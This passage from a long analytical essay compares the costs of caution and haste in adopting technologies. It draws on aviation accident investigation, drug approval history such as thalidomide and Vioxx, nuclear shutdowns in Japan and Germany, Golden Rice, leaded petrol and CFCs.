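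Investigators also have to find the cause and publish it. Under an international convention, the country where a crash happens must investigate, but IATA found that only 63% of reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 met this obligation. The figure was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa. The industry therefore misses many of the lessons from its accidents, even though it is wealthy and has wreckage, flight recorders and a century of practice to draw on.

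The critics' precedent is a good one where these conditions held, as they did for most of aviation's history. People learned about fog, engine failures and tired pilots by flying, and they would have learned little about them by waiting on the ground until 1926. The precedent gives much weaker support to skipping tests that engineers could have done in a tank or a simulator.

Learning from accidents also involved deaths among people who had never agreed to take part. The airmail pilots knew the risk and joked that they belonged to a "suicide club", but the Comet's passengers had bought tickets for an aircraft certified as airworthy. The Air India crash in June 2025 killed 19 people on the ground, as the Flight Safety Foundation records, and the El Al crash in Amsterdam killed 39. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle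 across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators learned a good deal from her death, but she had not consented to be part of the test.

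## Trials before sale in medicine

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first test it on people who have agreed to take the risk, then persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. Most other countries have similar laws. These are the clearest current example of laws that require evidence before sale, but they let companies develop a drug, and give it to thousands of people in trials, before anyone knows that it is safe.

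### The disasters behind the rule

In 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that doctors had been using safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. According to the FDA, the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then began production without testing whether it was poisonous. The law did not require such a test. Akst (2013), in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, counts 71 adults and 34 children who died after taking it. Tests on a few laboratory animals would probably have revealed the danger within days, so people learned almost nothing from the accident that they could not have learned beforehand.

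According to the FDA, a bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. After the deaths, Congress passed it, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, usually 60 days. Companies could also hand out unapproved drugs for "investigational" use with almost no supervision.

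The next disaster, thalidomide, exposed that second weakness. Companies sold the sedative in Europe and elsewhere from 1957. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In the United States, the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey held up a company's application to sell the drug because she thought the testing was inadequate. Meanwhile, the company had distributed over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). About 20,000 patients took them, 624 of whom were reportedly pregnant, and the doctors had no legal duty to tell any of them that the drug was experimental. Seidman counts ten deformed babies whose mothers took tablets from American supplies, while the FDA links 17 births in the country to the drug.

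Kelsey's delay on thalidomide protected Americans because doctors in other countries were discovering the harm in the meantime, although people often describe it as a regulator spotting a danger in time. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA had not rejected the drug and might well have approved it eventually. It quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the stricter law of 1962 would not have kept thalidomide out, partly because many rodents tolerate the drug, which limits what tests on them can show. If every country had waited without doing the right animal tests, they would have learned nothing from waiting.

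Congress passed the 1962 amendments unanimously. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on the complaint that companies charged high prices for drugs of doubtful value, so although a safety disaster prompted the law, its main new requirement was proof of effectiveness. Companies had to show in well-controlled studies that a drug did what they claimed. They also had to submit their plans before testing it on people, and the investigators had to obtain consent. A drug could no longer reach the market just because a deadline had passed; as the FDA notes, the agency first had to approve it.

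### Testing in growing groups

This table combines figures from the FDA, MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* and Emory Hope Clinic's *About Clinical Trials*.

| Stage | People exposed | Typical length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | None | 2–6.5 years | Find signs of poisoning and of a useful effect |
| Phase 1 | 20–80, usually healthy volunteers | 1.5 years | Find tolerable doses and common side effects |
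| Phase 2 | Up to a few hundred patients | 2 years | Get first evidence that the drug works |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 patients, occasionally up to 30,000 | 1–4 years | Measure benefits and less common harms |
| Phase 4, after approval | Several thousand in studies, besides ordinary patients | No fixed limit | Find rare or delayed harms |

Before phase 1, the company sends the FDA its animal results and its plan for the trials. The FDA has 30 days to review them, according to University of Florida Biotility, and can stop the trial if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. So the law requires some confidence in the drug's safety before the first human test, though weaker evidence is enough at that stage because only a few dozen people could be harmed. In larger trials, an independent committee usually watches the results as they arrive and can recommend stopping early if the drug is hurting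 people or is working so well that it would be wrong to withhold it from the comparison group.

A trial in London in March 2006 shows why the first group is small. Six healthy men took an experimental antibody called TGN1412 at 1/500 of the dose monkeys had tolerated, a safety margin five times the one toxicologists commonly use. Within hours all six were gravely ill, and several organs began to fail. All six survived. The doctors had dosed them minutes apart, so the others had already received the drug when the first man reacted. Regulators now expect investigators to treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the others.

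Drugs enter phase 3 trials only after looking promising in animals and in smaller trials, yet the FDA estimates that only 25–30% of them go further. This is good evidence that early confidence in a drug is often misplaced.

An approved drug can still cause harm. Even under the 1938 act, which mentioned only safety, officials could not use "safe" in its ordinary sense. FDA commissioner George Larrick told Congress that the dictionary definition would have forced nitroglycerin and insulin off the market, so for lifesaving drugs his staff also considered whether the drug worked. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that if thalidomide cured leukaemia, it would be on sale. The FDA did later approve thalidomide, in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy. The hazard to a foetus was the same as in 1961,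 but the benefit was much larger and doctors knew how to avoid the harm.

### What the trials of rofecoxib missed

Even a large trial can miss a harm, because the statistical rule that limits aircraft testing also applies to drugs. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the trial shows only that the effect probably occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 people. If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 could suffer it.

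The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, caused a harm that was much more common than this, but harder to recognise. The FDA approved it in May 1999, after trials that mostly lasted a few months and included roughly 5,000 arthritis patients. The drug caused fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. In 2000, Merck published a trial with about 8,000 patients in which 0.4% of those on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on an older drug, naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, and Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts.

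Another trial, which tested whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel, did have a placebo group. Patients on rofecoxib suffered 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients per year, compared with 0.78 for those on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

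The difference between the two groups was one extra event a year for every 140 patients. Doctors who treat older people expect some of them to have heart attacks anyway, and cannot tell which of those attacks a drug caused. The deformities from thalidomide were so unusual that doctors noticed them in ordinary practice, but rofecoxib's harm showed up only when researchers compared large groups over a long time. Even then, the matter remained unsettled for nearly four years after the evidence from 2000, partly because the FDA had no general power to order new safety trials of a drug it had already approved. Congress gave it that power in 2007.

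A panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 in February 2005 that rofecoxib could return to the market, although it never did. They knew about the heart attacks but disagreed about whether some patients would still be better off with the drug.

### Peltzman's missing drugs

The extra evidence adds a lot of paperwork. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to the FDA for a new product in 1938, and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

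In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman tried to measure what patients had lost because of the 1962 drug amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient had never been sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The number had already fallen before the law changed, from 63 in 1959 to a low of 27. To allow for this, Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948–1962 that predicted new drugs from earlier prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. The model reproduced the earlier slump and predicted a recovery to about 41 a year. Peltzman attributed the whole gap between that prediction and the actual average, about 25 drugs a year, to the amendments.

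Peltzman concluded that companies had sold few worthless drugs before 1962, and that the amendments had kept out good and bad drugs alike. He reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors, they would have bought less of a new drug once they had experience with it. But demand for the older drugs held up about as well as demand for those introduced under the new law. He put the lost benefits at $300–400 million a year and the cost of weaker price competition at $50 million. Patients saved at most $100–150 million on ineffective drugs, and probably less than half of that. The net loss was comparable to a tax of 5–10% on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

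The model is based on only 15 yearly observations, and its estimate of the law's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed after 1962, including the industry's alarm over thalidomide. A comparison with Britain, which had suffered far more from thalidomide, partly addresses this second problem. The number of new drugs introduced in the United States was 1.13 times the British number in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times in 1966–71. A worldwide decline would not have changed that ratio so much, so a good part of the fall was probably specific to the United States.

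The FDA told a Senate committee in 1973 that Peltzman had counted the wrong thing, since the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that deciding which drugs were important was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant change.

The most damaging criticism of Peltzman's study is that it uses sales to measure medical value. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, argued that doctors often prescribe drugs they should hardly use at all. Seidman notes that doctors learn little from their own experience without large controlled experiments. Rofecoxib sold very well for years while doctors could not see the harm, which supports both points and shows that steady sales don't prove a drug is good. Peltzman also checked his result against ratings by the American Medical Association. On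 a deliberately harsh reading, its reviewers considered 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 ineffective or unproven, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. That looks like a real improvement, though the numbers are small, and Peltzman calculated that the money wasted on such drugs was modest either way.

The article leaves out drug safety. Seidman summarises a longer study in which Peltzman thought the amendments had so far neither made drugs significantly safer nor blocked a major advance. Peltzman also thought people would probably gain by accepting a higher chance of another thalidomide in return for faster progress. Seidman calls that part of the analysis highly speculative, and quotes a government economist who thought the evidence could not support a firm judgement about the amendments' overall effect.

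### The drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971 in Britain, the United States or both. He reviewed the medical evidence for most of them and surveyed doctors in the two countries. He found that the United States lagged well behind, that British doctors considered many of the drugs unavailable there important, and that side effects from new drugs had done little harm in Britain. By his account, the United States had "lost more than it has gained" from its greater caution.

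Wardell's work persuaded officials more than Peltzman's had. The FDA had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and members of its staff blamed one official who distrusted anything the companies told him. In 1973 the agency assured the Senate that Americans were missing nothing of value. A year later, Richard Crout, the head of its drugs bureau, retracted that assurance and said the legal standards inevitably caused some delay.

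When Nelson pressed Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans couldn't get, Peltzman mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs that suited some patients with asthma better than the American alternative. Practolol later proved to damage the eyes and abdominal lining of some patients, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Oxprenolol had no such problem. A regulator who delayed both drugs would protect some patients from practolol and harm others by withholding oxprenolol, without being able to tell at the time which drug was the dangerous one.

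Politicians scrutinize the approval of harmful drugs more than the failure to approve useful ones. People harmed by an approved drug can testify, but people who die for lack of an unapproved one seldom know it could have saved them. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt could not find a single congressional hearing that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. This gives officials a reason to approve drugs more slowly than the evidence warrants. Some of the delay, however, came from a shortage of reviewers rather than the demand for evidence. After 1992, fees from companies let the FDA hire more reviewers, and it now often approves drugs before its European counterpart.

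### How strict the test should be

A useless drug may pass a trial by luck, and a good one may fail. By convention, regulators accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug passes, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated which error rate would do patients the least harm.

They measured both errors on a scale of lost health from 0 (none) to 1 (death). From American data on the side effects of medical treatment in general, they put the cost of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient. The cost of rejecting a good drug is the severity of the disease, *s*, which they estimated from deaths and disability among people who have it. Let *N* be the number of patients with the disease, *n* the number in each of the trial's two groups, α the chance that a useless drug passes, and β the chance that a good one fails. If a new drug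 is as likely to work as not, the expected cost is

½ × 0.07 × (*N*α + *n*) + ½ × *s* × *N*(β + γ*n*)

The *n* in the first bracket stands for trial patients who take a useless drug. γ*n*, where γ is a small constant, stands for the delay for everyone else when a trial of a good drug gets bigger. Montazerhodjat and Lo looked for the trial size and pass mark that minimize the total.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients per group |
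|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The final version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts the optimal significance threshold at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

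Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer in trials of the size in the table, and half of the drugs work. If a useless drug has the usual 2.5% chance of passing, about 40 good drugs and one useless one pass. Raising that chance to 27.9% lets through about 49 good drugs and 14 useless ones. On these figures, the nine extra good drugs are worth the 13 extra useless ones, because missing a good drug does ten times as much harm as approving a useless one.

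The exact percentages depend on numbers that nobody knows well, such as the chance that a new drug works. If that chance is 60% instead of 50%, the best error rate for pancreatic cancer rises to 51.2%. If it is 25%, closer to the share that gets through phase 3, the best rate for a trial of the same size is about 16%. A laxer standard would also lower the chance by encouraging companies to submit weaker candidates. But 16% is still several times the conventional figure, so the case for a looser standard in deadly, untreatable diseases looks fairly robust. The FDA has several programmes that speed up such drugs, though Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the published descriptions that they use a different error rate. The agency has more recently drafted guidance on Bayesian statistics, the approach behind this calculation and the subject of *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*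 (2026).

The calculation also supports a stricter standard when mistakes do more harm. After the trial, the rule amounts to approving a pancreatic cancer drug if the chance that it works is above about 9%, and a prostate cancer drug if that chance is above about 58%. These figures assume that a bad drug harms only the patients who take it. If it could also harm large numbers of other people, the harm from a wrong approval would no longer be limited to one life per patient, and the required confidence could rise close to certainty.

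### Why this works for medicines

Drug regulators judge a long series of similar products, so an error rate such as 2.5% makes sense, and each failure can improve the tests for the next drug, as happened after thalidomide and TGN1412. Someone deciding whether to approve a technology that people will build only once has no comparable record of failures, and can only guess at the value that Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula sets at 50%.

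Drug trials can also be kept small, because a drug given to one volunteer rarely affects anyone else. Investigators can expose 20 people and stop. There are exceptions, such as thalidomide, which harmed children who had not consented to the risk, and antibiotics, whose heavy use breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. But a trial of an organism that spreads by itself, or of an explosion that might ignite the atmosphere, would put everyone at risk, not only the volunteers.

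Because patients are treated separately, a trial can also have a control group. Researchers identified rofecoxib's harm by counting heart attacks among people taking the drug and similar people taking a placebo. A technology that reaches everyone at once leaves no control group, and some of its effects, such as a loss of trust between people, are much harder to count than heart attacks.

Finally, the FDA can refuse an application before the drug goes on sale, and the company can't legally sell it without the agency's approval. A refusal also protects Americans when other countries approve the drug, because a drug sold in Germany does little harm in the United States. The United States even benefited from Europe's experience with thalidomide, which provided evidence of the drug's harms. If a technology's harms cross borders, one country's refusal protects its people much less, and they may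 be harmed by the same disaster that reveals the danger.

A one-off technology may still allow tests of its parts or of smaller versions. But these tests can replace phase 1 only if they pose little of the danger and resemble a full test closely enough for the results to apply. Otherwise the developers have to rely on calculation or containment before the first full test.

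## What delay and haste have cost

Peltzman's estimate of what American patients lost through missing drugs is one of several attempts to measure the harm caused by caution. Other economists have looked for deaths that followed when governments closed nuclear power stations or held back a genetically engineered rice. Companies have also caused harm by selling products too soon, such as leaded petrol and the refrigerants called CFCs. All these estimates compare what happened with a world nobody observed, so they depend heavily on what the researchers assume about that world.

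### Closing nuclear power stations

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station, and three of its reactors melted down. By May 2012, Japan had shut down all its reactors, and most stayed shut for years while officials reviewed their safety. Power companies burned imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, examined whether people died because they could afford less heating. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. They compared deaths in 21 large cities and found that very cold weather became deadlier where electricity had become more expensive. They attribute at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. Those cities hold about 28% of Japan's population, so the national total would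 be about 4,600 if people elsewhere reacted in the same way.

This assumes that nothing else made cold weather deadlier in the regions with the largest price rises. The government was also urging people to save electricity, with stricter targets where shortages were worse, and some households may have turned down the heating for that reason. Any resulting deaths would still be due to the shutdown, but lower prices would not have prevented them.

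Neidell and colleagues point out that higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident, to which they attribute about 1,230 deaths, nearly all from the evacuation. That comparison is the wrong way to judge the shutdown, because the shutdown could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. Its benefit lay in any later accidents it prevented, which nobody can count. Japan used the time to create a new regulator in 2012, which issued stricter standards in 2013 and made companies prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis before restarting a reactor. Japan could probably have learned much the same while keeping the less exposed reactors running.

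Germany faces little risk from tsunamis, but its government closed almost half of the country's reactors immediately after the Fukushima accident and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used records from power stations to predict how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and net imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of this came from deaths due to air pollution, about 1,100 a year according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). This is nearly $8 million per death, so the total depends on the monetary value placed on a life. The final version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) gives a lower range of €3–8 billion a year.

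The most questionable assumption in this comparison is that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. If the promise to give up nuclear power helped win political support for renewables, the reactors would have replaced less coal than the model predicts.

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that the phase-out was worthwhile only if one greatly overestimates the risk or cost of a nuclear accident. A rough calculation supports them. The world's commercial reactors have had two accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, Germany's 17 reactors would have one about every 600 years. If each accident cost €200 billion, somewhat more than the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, closing the reactors would save an average of about €0.3 billion a year. Two accidents are too few to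 give a precise rate, but tripling the rate would raise the saving to only about €1 billion a year. At the original rate, an accident would have to cost about €2 trillion for the saving to reach the bottom of the €3–8 billion range.

### What the world gained from nuclear power

Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated how many more people would have died if the world had never used nuclear power. They assumed that fossil fuels, about 95% coal and 5% gas, would have supplied the electricity that reactors produced from 1971 to 2009. They then multiplied the electricity from each source by the deaths it causes per terawatt-hour (about a year's electricity for 100,000 American homes). Most of these deaths come from air pollution, but the figures also include accidents.

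| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal (77 in China) | 28.7 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 |
| Nuclear power | 0.07 |

Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power avoided 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900. They think the second figure may be much too high, because by 2006 a United Nations committee had conclusively linked only 43 deaths to radiation from Chernobyl. Others expect Chernobyl to eventually cause thousands of cancer deaths, but even 40,000 would be about 2% of the deaths avoided.

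The first figure is much less certain. The death rates for coal and gas could be four times too high or too low. The fuel assumed to replace nuclear power matters even more, since gas kills about a tenth as many people as coal for the same amount of electricity. If gas had replaced all the nuclear power, the number of deaths avoided would be below 200,000. Coal was the world's main fuel for electricity throughout the period, so assuming a mix dominated by coal is reasonable, but some countries might have burned more gas or used less electricity. Kharecha and Hansen also leave out any deaths that might follow if civilian nuclear programmes help countries to build weapons, because nobody can meaningfully estimate them.

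Kharecha and Hansen compare nuclear power with no nuclear power, but an advocate of a pause would want to know the effect of a delay. Suppose nuclear power had grown exactly as it did, but five years later. By 2009, total nuclear output would have been lower by the amount that reactors actually produced in the last five years. Kharecha and Hansen estimate that reactors prevented about 76,000 deaths a year in the decade to 2009, so the delay would have led to about 380,000 more deaths. To outweigh those deaths, the extra years of study would have had to prevent something far worse than all the reactor accidents so far, such as a nuclear war made possible by the spread of reactor technology.

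Both shutdowns involved reactors that had already run for years. Closing a working power station removes its electricity at once, and people know fairly well what will replace it. A pause before a technology is developed delays benefits that are further away and harder to predict, so the losses from the shutdowns are a poor guide to the losses from such a pause. Golden Rice is a closer comparison, because opponents have asked for proof of safety before farmers plant it widely.

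### Golden Rice

Children who get too little vitamin A can go blind and are more likely to die of infections. In 2000, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer published a way to make rice grains produce beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, but more than two decades later hardly anyone eats this rice.

In *Golden Rice: no progress to be seen. Do we still need it?*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) defend their 2014 estimate that India lost about 1.4 million life years in a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. A child who dies at five loses perhaps 60 years, so the figure is equivalent to about 23,000 such deaths, though people sometimes misread it as 1.4 million lives.

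The estimate comes from a model of option value, like Arrow and Fisher's. A government that looked only at the health benefits would have approved the rice, so under the model India must have seen other costs of at least $199 million a year. Wesseler and Zilberman interpret this figure as a measure of the opponents' power. The model's weakest assumption is that the rice was available from about 2000. If breeders were still developing it then, the estimate wrongly includes development time as political resistance.

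The rice of 2000 was a demonstration in a laboratory variety, with at most 1.6 micrograms of beta carotene and similar substances per gram. In 2005, Syngenta researchers published a version with up to 23 times as much. Breeders then had to cross the new genes into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. In 2014, the International Rice Research Institute reported that its leading candidate yielded less than ordinary rice. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that such problems, rather than activists, explained most of the delay. Supporters of the rice reply that regulation also slowed the breeding, because it restricted field trials and made it expensive to test more than one candidate. Both explanations are probably partly right, so opponents and regulators are probably responsible for only some of the 1.4 million life years. Wesseler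 and Zilberman still argued in 2016 that "misguided regulations" had cost millions of healthy life years.

It is also unknown how many poor families would buy yellow rice. According to *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* (2026), one cooked cup can supply 30–50% of the vitamin A a young child needs on average. About 15.5% of Filipino children under five, or two million, are deficient, though vitamin capsules and fortified food already reach some of the same children.

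The Philippines came closest to growing the rice on a large scale. Its government issued a permit for commercial planting in July 2021, according to PhilRice, the state institute that developed the local variety. The farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others went to court. *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts* (2025) traces these groups' challenges to genetically modified crops in the country back to 2002. On 17 April 2024, the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit. That August, it removed one item from its order on due process grounds but upheld the rest, citing the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crop's impact, the Inquirer reported. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in early December 2025, and the halt remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

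The phrase "full scientific certainty" also appears in the Rio Declaration's weak form of precaution, but the court turned it into a demand that no crop could meet if judges applied it literally. The order's condition for lifting the halt is easier to meet, at least on paper. Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (2024) describes a halt to planting and field testing until the parties have dealt with all safety, health and legal issues. But researchers need field tests to settle some of the safety issues, so halting those tests is close to waiting without learning.

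GMWatch's *All commercial propagation of golden rice and Bt eggplant must be stopped* welcomed the ruling because the judges insisted on proper risk assessment. That is a fair demand if the government's review was poor. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), which covers a similar crop, MASIPAG also argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and that the remedy is higher incomes rather than "techno-fixes". Poverty may well be the main cause, but a child who is deficient now could benefit from golden rice before the family's income rises. NAST PHL, the national science academy, complained that the court was unnecessarily delaying overdue innovations.

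The Philippines allows other engineered crops despite the halt. Filipino farmers grow genetically engineered corn on 741,000 hectares, according to Manila Bulletin. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that the government approved a rice enriched with iron and zinc for commercial planting in April 2026. ISAAA promotes biotechnology and worked with an industry group to organise the event that the publication describes.

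### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, or igniting fuel at the wrong moment. This let manufacturers build more powerful engines. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and several public health experts wrote early on to warn the company or the government. Sales began in 1923. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive became delirious and died.

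The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales of leaded petrol. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning from exhaust fumes would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. A committee of experts then spent about seven months studying 252 men in Ohio, mainly drivers and garage workers. They found no clear cases of poisoning from the petrol and saw no good grounds for a ban, but they warned that the harm might take longer to appear and asked the government to keep studying it as more people used the fuel. Sales resumed in 1926. The government did not pay for the research, and scientists with industry funding did most of the work on the subject for the next forty years.

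The pause on leaded petrol lasted about a year and ended because a short study of adult men had found nothing alarming. Nobody had studied children, who are more vulnerable to lead, and nobody had to show that long exposure was safe. The United States began to phase the fuel out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

*Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person. The researchers estimated childhood blood lead levels for people born since 1940, then applied the link that earlier studies had found between childhood lead and IQ. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so they inferred earlier levels from the amount of lead in petrol. Children also took in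 lead from paint, water pipes and food cans, and the link with IQ could partly reflect poverty. For these reasons the total could be far from the true figure, but few researchers doubt that the damage was large.

A test in the 1920s could not have detected a loss of two or three IQ points. Detecting it took careful measurements of lead in large numbers of children, which researchers published only from the 1970s. But officials did not need to know the exact harm to stop cars from spreading a known poison along the roads. They could also have waited with little loss, since engineers already knew that mixing alcohol into petrol reduced knocking.

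### CFCs

Midgley also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1930, Midgley demonstrated this to other chemists by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

Any test that a cautious regulator might have ordered would have gone well, because CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground. But this is also why they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet light:

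Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle many thousands of times. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger in *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes* (1974). By then, companies were making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year.

In 1930, nobody could plausibly have found out that CFCs damage the ozone layer. The first theory of how the layer forms appeared that year, and no instrument could detect traces of CFCs in the air until the late 1950s. When the British scientist James Lovelock found them over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, he saw no conceivable hazard. By 1934, laboratory experiments had shown that chlorine helps light to break down ozone. A research programme on long-lived gases might have revealed the danger a few years before Molina and Rowland did, but not before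 CFCs went on sale.

By 1974, the danger from CFCs had been foreseen, but it was still disputed. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while manufacturers asked for more proof and other uses kept growing. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica that no model had predicted. In 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, and they later tightened the limits into a phase-out.

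In *Estimates of Ozone Depletion and Skin Cancer Incidence to Examine the Vienna Convention Achievements*, Slaper and colleagues (1996) estimated how ozone depletion would affect skin cancer rates in the United States and north-west Europe. They expected rates to peak around 2060 at almost 10% above their earlier level, even with the phase-out. Rates would have quadrupled by 2100 without any limits. These estimates assumed that people would keep spending as much time in the sun, which is doubtful if the danger had become that obvious.

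In 1925, it would have been reasonable to require General Motors to show that long exposure to exhaust from leaded gasoline was safe, and the company could not have done so. CFCs would have easily met the same standard, and everyone would have been wrong to think them safe. A rule strict enough to keep CFCs off the market would have left households with refrigerants that were already killing people. Research and monitoring that continue after a product goes on sale, together with a readiness to withdraw it, limit this kind of harm. Thirteen years passed between the warning about CFCs and the treaty, and much of the damage from that period was avoidable.

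### Why the costs are hard to add up

These estimates count different things. Pollution tends to kill older people, who might lose about ten years each, so the 1.84 million deaths that nuclear power avoided come to roughly 18 million years of life. That benefit is about 80 times the estimated loss from the delay of Golden Rice in India when measured in deaths, but only 13 times when measured in years of life. Converting 824 million IQ points into either unit requires deciding how many points are worth a year of life.

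Almost all the deaths are also statistical. No family in Japan can know that a relative died because of the price of electricity, just as patients could rarely tell that the drug lag had harmed them. Harm spread thinly over many people is easier to ignore than a plane crash or a birth defect. Haste can cause such harm too, although people often say that the harm from delay is easier to ignore. An adult who lost three IQ points to leaded petrol as a child has no way of noticing.

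The German nuclear phase-out and leaded petrol look like opposite mistakes, but in both cases officials could have made a better decision with the evidence they had, by comparing the known harms of each option. In 2011, German leaders reacted to the danger of a reactor accident and gave too little weight to coal smoke, whose effects doctors had measured for decades. In 1926, American officials gave too little weight to lead.

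Estimates of the harm done by delay and by haste leave out catastrophes that could have happened but did not. A technology with a 1% chance of killing ten million people carries 100,000 expected deaths, but 99 times out of 100, the historical record will show none. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen noted that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. If industry had used bromine compounds in place of CFCs, the world could have had an ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s, and nobody would have been prepared for it. Estimates of the harm from CFCs leave out that risk because chemists happened to choose chlorine. Similarly, estimates of the harm from Japan's shutdown leave out a second meltdown that it may have prevented.

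## What collections of precedents can and cannot prove

Anyone can counter the story of Golden Rice with that of leaded petrol, and neither shows how the next technology will turn out. Some researchers have therefore collected many cases and looked for patterns. The European Environment Agency's surveys suggest that governments usually act on danger too late. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has found several cases where societies held back from valuable technologies. What these collections can prove depends on how the researchers found their cases.

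### Early warnings and false alarms

*Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2001) collects expert histories of 14 hazards, including asbestos, CFCs, overfishing and radiation. The histories record when the first warnings came, how authorities responded and what followed. In most of them, misplaced certainty that there was no harm helped to delay action. The agency thought a lack of political will had mattered more than a lack of trusted information.

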